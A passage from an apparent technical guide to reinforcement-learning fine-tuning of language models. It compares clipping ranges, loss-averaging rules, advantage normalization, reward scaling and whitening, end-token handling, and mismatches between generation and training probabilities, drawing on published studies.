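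Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested popular settings more carefully in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, comparing them in one framework on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each size, they trained both the base model and the aligned version, which had already been trained further to follow instructions and reason. Each batch had 128 math problems with eight responses each, and they evaluated the models on six math benchmarks.

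Clip-higher helped the aligned models and slowed their loss of entropy, but it had little effect on the base models' entropy and sometimes lowered their accuracy. Only about 0.3 percent of the base models' tokens were clipped, so the limit seldom mattered. These findings conflict with the results of Yu and colleagues, who also started from a base model. They took 16 steps per batch, which gave the ratios more time to reach the limit and may explain the difference.

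The best upper clip range also varied with model size. Among values from 0.2 to 0.32, the aligned 4-billion-parameter model did best at 0.32 and the 8-billion-parameter one at 0.28. Since 0.32 was the largest value tested, the smaller model might have done even better with a higher one. *Tricks or Traps?* suggests a "scaling law" for small models, but the shading on its accuracy curves shows fluctuation within a run, not the spread between seeds, so small differences between neighboring values may be noise.

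Researchers often copy the published pair of clip values anyway. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used 0.20 and 0.28. According to Pan, all seven frameworks he studied offer clip-higher.

There is less reason to raise the upper limit in RLHF than in reasoning runs. A reasoning run needs some rare tokens to become common, because they may start a new way of solving a problem. With a learned reward, a rare token that quickly becomes common may be the start of an exploit, like the summaries without spaces. An upper range of 0.2 is a sensible starting point. If entropy collapses and many tokens hit the upper limit, 0.28 is worth trying. If entropy collapses but few tokens hit the limit, the learning rate is a more likely cause.

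### Clipping the value model

PPO implementations often clip the value model's predictions as well. With V_old as the estimate from before the update,

V_clipped = V_old + clip( V − V_old, −ε_v, ε_v )

value loss = ½ · max[ (V − target)², (V_clipped − target)² ]

In the lunch example, the value estimate before "Sounds" was 0.40 and its target was 0.967. With ε_v = 0.2, clipping has no effect until the estimate rises above 0.60. The clipped error is then larger than the unclipped one, so the maximum of the two is the clipped error. That error doesn't depend on the estimate, so the gradient is zero.

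TRL calls this setting `cliprange_value`. Its usual value is also 0.2, but the policy's clip range is a proportion, whereas ε_v is in reward points. With rewards between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.2 is loose. The 1-billion-parameter reward model of Huang and colleagues gave scores with a standard deviation of 1.66, so correcting an estimate that was wrong by one standard deviation would take about nine rollout batches. Anyone who changes the reward model or rescales its scores should therefore rescale ε_v too. A persistently high value loss, with many value predictions at their limit, suggests that ε_v is too small. GRPO has no value model, so the setting doesn't apply there.

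### One ratio for a whole response

GSPO replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio per response, computed from the average of the tokens' log-ratios. Clipping then keeps or drops the gradient of the entire response. The table shows three ways the token probabilities of a 100-token response might change during an update.

| Change | Token ratios | Response ratio, averaged | Response ratio, not averaged |
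|---|---|---|---|
| One token becomes 25 percent more likely | 1.25 for one token, 1 for the rest | 1.0022 | 1.25 |
| Every token becomes 1 percent more likely | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.70 |
| Half the tokens rise by 10 percent, half fall by 10 percent | 1.10 and 0.90 | 0.995 | 0.605 |

With the usual token-level range of 0.2, only one token in the first response loses its gradient. With the GSPO recipe's ranges of 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above, the first two responses lose their whole gradient if their advantage is positive, and the third loses it if its advantage is negative. Applying the GSPO ranges to token ratios would stop nearly all learning. The two methods' logged clip fractions also aren't comparable.

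The last column matters because descriptions of GSPO differ. Khatri and colleagues write its ratio as the response's new probability divided by its old one, without averaging over length. Code that followed this formula would need a much wider clip range, and longer responses would hit the limit more easily. Before copying a GSPO clip range, a user should check whether the code divides the summed log-ratios by the response length.

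### How much each token counts

After clipping, the code combines the token losses into one number. Suppose a batch contains one response of 10 tokens and one of 100. The original GRPO loss averages within each response and then across responses, so each token in the short response gets a weight of 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20, and each token in the long one gets 1/200. Averaging over all tokens at once gives every token a weight of 1/110. The long response then has 91 percent of the total weight, compared with 50 percent under the original GRPO loss.

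Having more than one prompt allows more ways to average the loss. The next table adds a second prompt with two responses of 445 tokens each, which brings the total to 1,000 tokens.

| Averaging rule | Token in the 10-token response | Token in the 100-token response | Token in a 445-token response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per response | 1/40 | 1/400 | 1/1,780 |
| Per prompt | 1/220 | 1/220 | 1/1,780 |
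| Over all tokens | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| Fixed divisor of 1,000 tokens per response | 1/4,000 | 1/4,000 | 1/4,000 |

The per-prompt rule pools the tokens of each prompt's responses and gives every prompt equal weight. Khatri and colleagues classify DAPO's published formula as this rule. TRL's default "dapo" loss averages over all tokens in the batch, so "DAPO" can refer to two different weightings.

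No averaging rule can weight all tokens equally and all responses equally. Yu and colleagues argue for weighting tokens equally, because per-response averaging barely penalizes the repetition and gibberish in very long responses. In their runs, per-response averaging led to unhealthy growth in entropy and length. But *HISPO* (2026) points out that equal token weights give longer-than-average responses more of the total gradient. In a chat dataset, a few essay-length answers could outweigh many short ones.

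Memory limits can change the averaging rule even if no setting changes. Suppose the code averages over tokens within each micro-batch and then averages the micro-batches. If each micro-batch holds one response, each token in the 10-token response again has a weight of 1/20, and each token in the 100-token response has a weight of 1/200, even though the configuration file specifies a token average. A correct implementation counts the tokens in the whole mini-batch, across all GPUs, before dividing. One way to check this is to compute the gradient for the same few responses with two micro-batch sizes. The two gradients should match, apart from rounding.

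### Length bias and Dr. GRPO

Per-response averaging divides each response's loss by its length, so each token counts less in a longer response. With an advantage of −0.5, each token of a 10-token response has a penalty of 0.05, while each token of a 100-token response has a penalty of 0.005. Lengthening a bad response therefore reduces its per-token penalty. When the advantage is positive, the tokens of shorter responses are reinforced more strongly.

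Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this length bias in GRPO and proposed a fix called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). Dr. GRPO divides each response's summed loss by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of by the response's own length. It also does not divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation. They found length normalization in the PPO code of all five open projects they checked, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, although the PPO objective as they write it has no such term.

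The exact constant matters little under Adam, which cancels the scale of the gradient, but it changes when a limit on gradient size takes effect. With a limit of 1.0, a run that clips the gradient at every step under token averaging might never reach the limit if the loss is divided by a constant in the thousands.

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the fix by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on math problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer in both runs as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect answers much shorter. Accuracy was similar in the two runs. Responses also grew less with Dr. GRPO in a comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

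Other experiments suggest a similar mechanism. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that, with a supervised method, training on both correct and incorrect answers led to longer outputs than training on correct answers alone. However, length bias doesn't explain every GRPO result. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the unbiased loss to repeat its comparison of learning from correct and from incorrect answers, and the performance trends stayed the same.

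*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends checking the logs for response length that rises while accuracy stays flat. In RLHF, this pattern could come from the averaging rule or from a reward model that favors long answers. Logging length separately for responses with positive and negative advantages helps distinguish the two. The averaging rule is a plausible cause if only the negative-advantage responses get longer, but the reward model is worth checking if both groups do.

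### How much credit the fix deserves

The best-known result in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* is a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3 percent on AIME 2024. It averaged higher on five math tests than several other openly trained models of the same size, of which PRIME-Zero was the closest.

| Test | Dr. GRPO recipe | PRIME-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 43.3 | 16.7 |
| AMC | 62.7 | 62.7 |
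| MATH500 | 80.0 | 83.8 |
| Minerva Math | 30.1 | 36.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.0 | 40.9 |
| Average | 51.4 | 48.0 |

AIME 2024 accounts for the entire lead. The test has 30 problems, so the two AIME scores correspond to 13 and 5 correct answers. Without AIME, PRIME-Zero would lead 55.9 to 53.5.

The two models were also trained with different recipes, so even a clear lead wouldn't show that the loss caused it. Changing the prompt format alone had a large effect. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 26.5 with the standard Qwen template and 38.2 with no template. Removing the template therefore gives nearly half of the apparent improvement from 26.5 to 51.4 without any training.

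The direct comparison of GRPO and Dr. GRPO avoids these problems, but it changes the length term and the standard deviation together. Wrong answers became shorter, as the length argument predicts, so the new averaging rule is probably responsible for that change. None of the accuracy gains over other systems can be credited to aggregation alone. Yu and colleagues came closer to testing aggregation separately, and found that token-level averaging added one point. They valued it mainly for more stable training and healthier growth in length.

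### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO also changes how much each prompt counts. With eight responses per prompt and a reward of 0 or 1 for each, the advantages depend on how many responses are correct. The table uses the population standard deviation, which divides by eight.

| Correct responses | Divided: correct | Divided: incorrect | Not divided: correct | Not divided: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
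| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 | −0.500 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues call the effect a difficulty bias, because division gives extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard for the policy. *What Broke & Why* describes these prompts as having larger advantages than evenly split ones, which is true of the single unusual response (2.65 compared with 1) but not of the group as a whole. The average size of the advantages is 0.66 in a group with one correct response and 1 in an evenly split group. Without division, the averages are 0.22 and 0.5. Division therefore raises the lopsided group's weight from 44 to 66 percent of the evenly split group's.

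Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes a more serious problem when rewards are learned. Suppose the reward model gives four responses scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03. These scores are nearly identical, yet after division the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The policy then learns as much from what may be noise in the reward model as from a clear preference. This is a good reason to avoid the division in RLHF, especially when the reward model is weak.

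Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids this, because all prompts share the same divisor. But some implementations also subtract the batch mean instead of the group mean. If responses to an easy prompt average 3 points and responses to a hard one average 1, the batch mean is 2. A poor answer to the easy prompt, scoring 2.5, then has a positive advantage, while a good answer to the hard prompt, scoring 1.5, has a negative one.

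With a learned reward, the difference between the two prompts may not even reflect difficulty, because the reward model's training fixes only the score differences between responses to the same prompt. Subtracting the group mean removes each prompt's arbitrary level, and PPO's value model can learn to do the same. (The next section covers whitening in PPO.)

In *Tricks or Traps?*, the effect of dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards depended on the data. On easy problems, the policy soon got nearly everything right, so the standard deviation became very small and dividing by it made training unstable. Removing the division improved stability and accuracy. On hard problems, the rewards stayed varied, and removing the division made little difference. In another comparison that kept the group mean and changed only the divisor, the batch's standard deviation worked better than the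 group's for base models of both sizes.

Khatri and colleagues compared dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, dividing them by the batch's, and not dividing them at all. All three performed similarly, and the team chose the batch version because it was marginally better. Similar results from batch division and no division are expected, because Adam mostly cancels a divisor shared by the whole batch unless it changes quickly from one batch to the next.

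For RLHF with several responses per prompt, the best-supported way to compute advantages is to subtract the mean reward of that prompt's responses, then either divide by the batch's standard deviation or not divide at all. Code that divides should also log the standard deviation, because when it falls sharply, small differences in reward produce larger advantages.

### Changing the final level or only the speed

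A setting can look better in a short run because it learns faster, even if another setting would eventually match it. Khatri and colleagues designed their study, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, to separate these cases. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems with verifiable rewards and measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems. To each run they fitted the curve

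pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / ( 1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ )

where C is the compute used so far and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises, so these two describe speed. Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.015 of each other, and Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

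"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" tested settings in two stages, which produced different results. The first stage changed one setting at a time in a GRPO-like baseline, using about 4,000 GPU-hours per run. The second combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and changed each setting back in turn, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run.

| Setting | Changed in the baseline | Changed back in ScaleRL |
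|---|---|---|
| Loss type | GSPO and CISPO had much higher ceilings than DAPO | DAPO had a similar ceiling but learned more slowly |
| Precision of the final layer | 32-bit arithmetic raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little difference |
| Loss aggregation | Per-prompt averaging had the highest ceiling | Mainly affected speed |
| Advantage normalization | Similar results for all three versions | Mainly affected speed |

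CISPO, the loss type in ScaleRL, caps the probability ratio and uses it as a fixed weight on each token's gradient. A token beyond the limit still contributes, whereas PPO's clipping would drop it. The steepness B was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO's loss. If both runs had the same C_mid, DAPO would need about 16 percent more compute to reach 90 percent of its total gain. Khatri and colleagues also found CISPO much less sensitive to the choice of limit, which may be its greater advantage for someone who lacks the resources to tune it.

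The answers probably differ because the baseline was numerically fragile. An unstable run can have a low ceiling, and any of several changes may stabilize it. Once the other changes in ScaleRL have done so, the loss type matters less. So whether a setting affects the final level or only how fast the run gets there can depend on the rest of the recipe. Larger batches and a limit of about 32,000 tokens per response, instead of 14,000, still raised the ceiling of the full recipe, though they slowed early progress.

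The ceilings are estimates. Fits for the short runs started after about 1,500 GPU-hours, which left little of the curve to fit. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the plateau usually appears only late in training, far beyond most budgets. It compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which performance rises with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the data very well, and predictions for math were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit. The ceiling is therefore hard for most users to measure, and performance at their budget is more useful to them.

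The two controlled studies also got different results on how to average the loss. *Tricks or Traps?* found that averaging over tokens helped the 8-billion-parameter base model, but averaging per response was better for the aligned version on most datasets. In the ScaleRL study, per-prompt averaging did best, even though the model resembled the aligned one because it had already had extensive supervised training on worked solutions. Without repeated runs for each averaging method, the conflicting results could be due to the models, the response lengths or chance.

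Neither study used a learned reward model. An RLHF run usually starts from a fine-tuned model, so the per-response result for aligned models is relevant, but length bias is a reason to prefer token averaging or a fixed divisor. The evidence doesn't settle which rule to use, but keeping the rule the same across runs and recording it is more important than the choice.

Training speed also matters more when the reward is learned. With verifiable rewards, a faster setting reaches roughly the same plateau sooner, but with a learned reward, true quality can peak and then fall. If two settings differ only in speed and both runs stop after the same number of steps, the faster run may already be past the peak and produce worse samples, even though the setting itself is no worse. Comparisons of clip ranges and averaging rules in RLHF should therefore also match runs by their KL from the reference model.

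## Preparing text and reward scores

Before the code can compute an advantage, it has to format the prompt, find where the response ends and attach a score. Papers rarely list these choices in their hyperparameter tables. A mistake in any of these steps makes the policy learn from the wrong tokens or scores, usually without crashing the run.

### Formatting and truncating the prompt

A chat template turns a conversation into a single string, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on one format, and reinforcement learning has to use the same one. If a prompt lacks the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the policy may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Inputs to the reward model must also match the format of its own training data. If the reward model comes from a different model family, the code has to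 convert each response to plain text and then apply the reward model's template.

The placement of a single space can matter. Huang and colleagues' summarization prompts contain the forum's name, the title and the post, and end with "TL;DR:" with no space after the colon. Every summary starts with a space instead. Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word that follows it, so a prompt that ends in a space makes the model continue from a token sequence it has rarely seen.

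To truncate long prompts, Huang and colleagues set a limit of 512 tokens and removed the last paragraph of any post that exceeded it, which shortened one prompt from 519 tokens to 449. Cutting at the 512th token would have kept more of the post but lost the final "TL;DR:", which prompts the model to write a summary. Cutting off the end of a chat prompt can likewise remove the marker that opens the assistant's turn. But removing a paragraph can teach the model to invent details during supervised training, if the reference summary mentions something from that paragraph.

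Formatting errors usually show up in the first samples and as an unusually low score for the first rollout batch. A more direct test is to score a few hundred reference answers with the reinforcement-learning stage's scoring code and check that the results closely match those from the reward model's evaluation.

### Padding and position indices

Sequences in a batch have different lengths, so the code adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. For generation, the padding should go on the left, because the model continues from the last position and padding on the right would separate the prompt from the response. Huang and colleagues padded on the right for supervised and reward-model training, which don't involve generating text.

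The model also needs an attention mask, which makes it ignore the padding, and position indices that count only real tokens. In their 2023 article, Huang and colleagues give the example of a one-token prompt followed by two padding tokens and a three-token response. The real tokens should get positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the code counted every slot, the response would start at position 3 instead of 1, and its probabilities would depend on how much padding the batch needed.

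Hugging Face's Transformers library calculates token positions itself during generation. When Huang and colleagues also passed their own, the quality of the generated text collapsed. But they had to supply the positions in a separate forward pass that computes probabilities, so that the results would match OpenAI's.

When padding is handled correctly, it changes reward scores only by rounding error. Switching between left and right padding changed the average score of the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model by about 0.0005 points. To test new code, a user can score a response alone, then again in a batch with much longer ones. A difference of more than a few hundredths of a point suggests a problem with the attention mask or position IDs.

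### Why a model may never learn to stop

Many base models have no padding token, because pretraining joins texts end to end and needs no padding. A common workaround is to reuse the end token as padding. Supervised training code normally excludes padding from the loss, and it often identifies padding by its token ID. In that case, it also excludes the real end token of every answer, so the model isn't trained to stop when the answer is complete.

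Huang and colleagues therefore advise against this workaround and add a separate padding token. Their models learned to end summaries. Users who keep one token for both purposes need code that builds the loss mask from each answer's length.

If the supervised stage doesn't teach the model to produce end tokens, reinforcement learning may not fix the problem, because it can only reinforce end tokens that the policy samples. If every response runs to the length limit and receives the same fixed penalty, the scores don't distinguish better responses from worse ones. TRL logs the number of end tokens as `val/num_eos_tokens`. If this number is close to zero in the first batches while response length stays at the limit, the supervised stage is the first place to look for the cause.

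### Reading the score at the end token

A reward model produces a number at every token, but its training loss uses only the number at the end token. The other numbers have no defined meaning. For one summary that ends "leave me alone?", the 1-billion-parameter reward model of Huang and colleagues gave these values:

| Token | "leave" | "me" | "alone" | "?" | end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
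| Output | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The score of this summary is 0.65. Their code finds it by locating the first padding token and reading the score one position earlier. If the end token is also used for padding, the first padding token the code finds is the end token itself, so it returns the score before that, 0.24. If the summary had stopped at "alone", it would have returned −1.83. Huang and colleagues found that outputs before the end token were almost always negative, so an off-by-one error tends to lower all scores. Because neighboring outputs are related, the run may still make some progress, which makes the error harder to notice.

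### Responses without an end token

A response that reaches the length limit without an end token has no valid score. OpenAI's 2019 code gave a fixed score of −1 to any response without a period between tokens 16 and 24, as a rough test for a complete sentence. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's 2020 summarization code did the same for responses without an end token, and they call this method the "EOS trick".

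TRL's PPO trainer has a setting for this, `missing_eos_penalty`, but it is off by default. According to Hugging Face, it subtracts a constant from the score instead of replacing the score. The table shows how each treatment changes the scores of two unfinished responses.

| Treatment | Reward model outputs 2.0 | Reward model outputs −4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (TRL's PPO default) | 2.0 | −4.5 |
| Replace the score with −1 | −1 | −1 |
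| Subtract 1 from the score | 1.0 | −5.5 |
| Exclude the response from the loss | No effect on training | No effect on training |

The reward model's score for an unfinished response is meaningless. Replacing that score with a penalty removes it, but subtracting a penalty keeps it, so the response can still score well if the reward model happens to produce a high value at its last token. A paper that reports "a missing-end penalty of 1" could mean either method.

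Excluding cut-off responses makes sense when the length limit exists only to save memory, because a good answer that needed more room is then not penalized. In tests on math problems, Liu and colleagues found in *Tricks or Traps?* that this filtering improved accuracy and clarity on tasks with short to medium reasoning but helped little on tasks with very long reasoning. Exclusion also removes any pressure on the model to finish within the limit. If more responses are cut off, each batch contains fewer usable examples, but the average score of the remaining responses can still look healthy. The share of cut-off responses should therefore be logged alongside the score.

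For RLHF, a penalty is usually more suitable because users want complete answers, but the token limit has to be realistic. The summaries in the human comparisons were up to 169 tokens long, while Huang and colleagues' policy could generate only 53.

### Dropout and sampling temperature

Huang and colleagues disabled dropout in all three training stages because it keeps the probability ratios from starting at 1. LoRA adapters have their own dropout setting, which should also be zero.

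The simplest check is to process one rollout batch with a learning rate of zero. Apart from rounding, the ratios should then be 1 in every update epoch, and the KL from the reference model should be zero. TRL's averages from a normal run are less useful because they combine the first step with later ones, whose ratios should differ from 1.

That check can miss an error in the sampling temperature. To sample at temperature T, the code divides the model's raw outputs (logits) by T before turning them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. The code that computes log-probabilities for training must also divide by T, or it will use a different distribution from the one that produced the responses.

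In this example, the next token can only be "yes" or "no", the temperature is 0.7, and the reference model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 before its logits are divided by the temperature. The last column shows the average estimate when responses are sampled from the policy at temperature 0.7 but the code doesn't divide the logits.

| Policy's probability of "yes" before the division | True KL at temperature 0.7 | Estimate without the division |
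|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.038 | 0.068 |
| 0.65 | 0.010 | −0.007 |

The KL estimate is too high when the policy becomes more certain, as it usually does in RLHF, but its average can be negative when the policy becomes less certain. In an informal test, Huang and colleagues found that without dividing the logits by the temperature, KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse. The error disappears at a temperature of 1, so a run that works at TRL's GRPO default of 1 can fail at a lower temperature.

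### Starting the value model

There are two common ways to initialize PPO's value model. OpenAI's 2019 code added an output layer with all weights at zero, so every prediction started at 0. The 2020 summarization work started from a copy of the reward model, and Huang and colleagues did the same. They cite earlier research in which this improved the first updates and reduced drift.

A copy of the reward model still starts with poor predictions, because nobody trained its outputs in the middle of a response. In the summary shown above, the output was −4.99 after "GF" and −7.04 after the next word, "for". With these outputs, a value model would count the harmless word "for" as a loss of 2.05 points. If value clipping limits each correction to 0.2 points, moving a prediction from −5 to a final score of 0.65 takes about 28 rollout batches. A high value loss that falls over the first few dozen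 batches is therefore normal.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a study of PPO with learned reward models, compared several starting points for a 7-billion-parameter model. Results were similar whether the value model started from the reward model or from the supervised model with a new output layer, and differed mainly early in training. Training the value model alone before changing the policy made the run more stable. The paper recommends this instead of a learning-rate warm-up, because the policy's first updates then use better advantage estimates.

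Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, describe a similar precaution for reward models. Before training all the weights, they trained just the new output layer, because an untrained layer damaged the rest of the model early in training. The new layer's initial values probably matter less than training it first.

### Centering and scaling the scores

The zero point of reward scores is arbitrary, so in its 2020 work OpenAI shifted the scores to make the reference summaries average 0. The shift has little lasting effect on the advantages, but it changes the effect of giving a fixed score to responses without an end token. Once the scores are centered, a fixed score of −1 is one point worse than the average reference summary.

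Even then, a fixed score of −1 may not penalize unfinished responses. Huang and colleagues centered their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model this way, and it gave −3.4 and −4.0 to two complete summaries from their smallest supervised model. A policy that wrote such summaries would have scored higher by never finishing. The fixed score should be below nearly all scores of finished responses in the first rollout batch, and a histogram of those scores is enough to choose it.

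OpenAI's 2019 code also changed the scale. It sampled responses from the pretrained model, measured the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores, and used

new score = score/σ − μ/σ

Normalizing raw scores with a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 1.9 turns a score of 6.7 into 1. A β of 0.05 then has the same effect as a β of 0.095 on the raw scores.

Shifting or scaling all reward scores by the same amount doesn't make them comparable between prompts. Kutalev and Markoff give the example of a very good answer to one request that scores 1, while a mediocre answer to another scores 100. The gap between two answers' scores can also vary from prompt to prompt, even when people prefer one answer over the other equally strongly.

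### A whitening example

The corrections above happen once, after reward-model training. Whitening rescales the values again in every batch or mini-batch:

whitened value = (value − mean) / √(variance + 10⁻⁸)

OpenAI's code whitened advantages this way. For rewards, it added the mean back, which changes the spread but keeps the average. The option's name is confusing, because `shift_mean=False` restores the original mean.

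Huang and colleagues illustrate reward whitening with nine values, from 1.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1. The mean is 1.6 and the squared deviations add up to 0.6. TensorFlow's function divides this sum by 9, which gives the biased variance, 0.0667. PyTorch's function divides by 8 by default, which gives the unbiased variance, 0.0750.

| Original reward | TensorFlow | PyTorch default |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.051 | 0.139 |
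| 1.6 | 1.600 | 1.600 |
| 2.0 | 3.149 | 3.061 |

The deviations from the mean are 6 percent larger in TensorFlow. With thousands of values the difference is negligible, but a port that whitens very small batches won't match the original exactly. Passing `unbiased=False` to PyTorch's function removes the difference.

Small batches also make the mean unreliable, as the tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. The standard error of the mean is 35 percent of the standard deviation for eight independent values, compared with 4 percent for 512. Computing the statistics over the whole rollout batch, before splitting it into mini-batches, reduces this noise.

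### Whitening and shorter summaries

Huang and colleagues trained their summarization models with and without reward whitening. The whitened runs produced shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to the human-written references less often. But at similar summary lengths, the two versions performed about equally well. GPT-3.5 also preferred longer summaries in general, so the lower win rate may reflect length more than quality. Longer summaries may also be better because they can cover more of a post, and this experiment can't separate that from a bias toward length.

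Huang and colleagues don't explain why whitening shortened the text, but the formula suggests a reason, because only the end token carries the score. Suppose every response in a batch has ten tokens, the final score is 2 and all KL terms are zero. The mean reward per token is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.6. After whitening with the mean restored, the end token's reward is 3.2, and each of the other nine tokens gets

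(0 − 0.2)/0.6 + 0.2 = −0.133

The total is still 2, but each extra token now lowers the reward by 0.133, so whitening has created a length penalty. If the final score were −2, each extra token would instead raise the reward by 0.133, giving the policy a reason to write more. The effect on length therefore depends on the zero point of the scores. The details also depend on whether the code whitens padding positions, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

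TRL's PPO trainer leaves reward whitening off by default, which seems right for RLHF. Anyone who turns it on should log response length and compare win rates at equal length.

### Tests of reward scaling with learned rewards

The 2023 experiments in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* are still among the few that vary these settings with a learned reward model. They used a random subset of Chinese dialogue data, and the researchers stopped many runs once they saw the trend, so the results are better evidence about stability than about final quality.

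Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made little difference to PPO's behavior. Normalizing the rewards and then clipping extreme values kept training stable for longer. Looser clipping produced higher rewards late in training, but these didn't mean better answers in human evaluation. Normalizing and clipping advantages had similar effects. The researchers advise against combining many of these methods, because limits on advantages and on the value model sometimes conflicted.

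The final recipe, PPO-max, normalizes and clips rewards using statistics from the whole run so far, adds a KL penalty, and trains the value model first. It stayed stable for 10,000 steps. *Delve into PPO*, another paper on this work, identifies constraints on the policy as the key factor. The ablations agree with this, since reward scaling alone only delayed the problem, while a KL penalty gave lasting stability.

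When training collapsed in the study, the losses still converged normally and the reward rose, so neither was a warning sign. Useful signs were growing KL, longer responses and falling perplexity. The fall in perplexity meant that the policy was assigning very high probability to its own text. The scores also developed a long tail, which an average hides, so it is worth logging a histogram of scores for each batch.

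Kutalev and Markoff, by contrast, found that training often diverged suddenly when they normalized rewards with a moving mean and standard deviation. Normalizing the advantages in each batch worked much better. They don't say whether they also clipped the rewards or trained the value model first, either of which might explain why PPO-max remained stable.

Their preferred method had a drawback late in training. Whitening gives the advantages the same spread in every batch, even after the policy has stopped improving. The gradient then stays about as large as before but consists increasingly of noise, and the model slowly gets worse. Kutalev and Markoff recommend stopping training at this point or lowering the learning rate. A flat score curve with an unchanged gradient size is a sign of this problem. A learning rate that decays to zero offers some protection.

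### Newer tests

Most tests from 2025 and 2026 concern methods that generate several responses per prompt. *Magistral* (2025) found no significant difference between normalizing advantages within a mini-batch, within each prompt's group, or not at all when training on problems with checkable answers. But normalization can matter more when prompts differ greatly or rewards are close together. In a document-search task, *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) reports that normalizing over the whole batch made training almost useless, because differences in query difficulty dominated the advantages. Subtracting only the group mean worked best. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), which gives different advantages to different parts of a response, found that dividing by a very small standard deviation could inflate the advantages and lower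 performance.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports the closest of these tests to RLHF, in which another language model graded open-ended answers. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward. The likely reason is again that division inflates small differences between answers of nearly equal quality. The result comes from a single diagnostic setup with a 7-billion-parameter policy, and a higher reward from a model grader doesn't prove that people would prefer the answers.

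## Checking that generation and training compute the same probabilities

Probability ratios and KL estimates depend on the probability the policy assigned to each token. In most large runs, one program computes that probability while generating the text and another computes it during training, and the results differ slightly even when the weights are identical. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew attention to this training-generation mismatch in August, and within weeks verl, OpenRLHF and several other libraries had added their proposed correction. The mismatch can make a run collapse while the usual KL curve stays flat, so it needs separate checks.

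### Why libraries use two programs

During generation, the model produces one token at a time. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang speeds this up by saving intermediate results from earlier tokens and working on many responses at once. During training, the model processes all tokens of a finished response in parallel. Training also requires storing gradients and optimizer states and spreading them over many GPUs, which PyTorch's FSDP and NVIDIA's Megatron are built to do.

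*On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter run in which generation took about 70 percent of the training time. An engine that generates twice as fast would shorten such a run by about 35 percent, which is why most teams accept using separate programs for generation and training. A small run can instead generate with the training software, as TRL's GRPO trainer does unless the user turns on vLLM, which avoids most of the mismatch but takes longer.

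### Sources of the difference

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In bf16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1, and adding 0.003 again still gives 1. But adding the two 0.003s first gives 0.006, and 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078. GPU routines, called kernels, usually add in higher precision, but they still round their results, and the generation and training programs often use different kernels.

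The order of additions can also change within one program. A kernel splits a large sum into pieces, and it may split the sum differently when the batch is larger, so a token's probability can depend on which other responses share the batch. Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 work on nondeterministic inference defined the property that such a kernel lacks, batch invariance. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) explains this property as the requirement that neither the size of a batch nor its other members should affect the computation for one member.

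Without batch invariance, a fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same rollouts, because the batches on a busy server depend on timing. Once one sampled token differs, the rest of the response can diverge. A new version of the inference engine may also change the rollouts by replacing kernels, so a rerun needs the same engine version as well as the same seed.

Mixture-of-experts models make the mismatch between generation and training probabilities worse. In each expert layer, a small router sends every token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal router scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the router picks, so the token passes through different weights.

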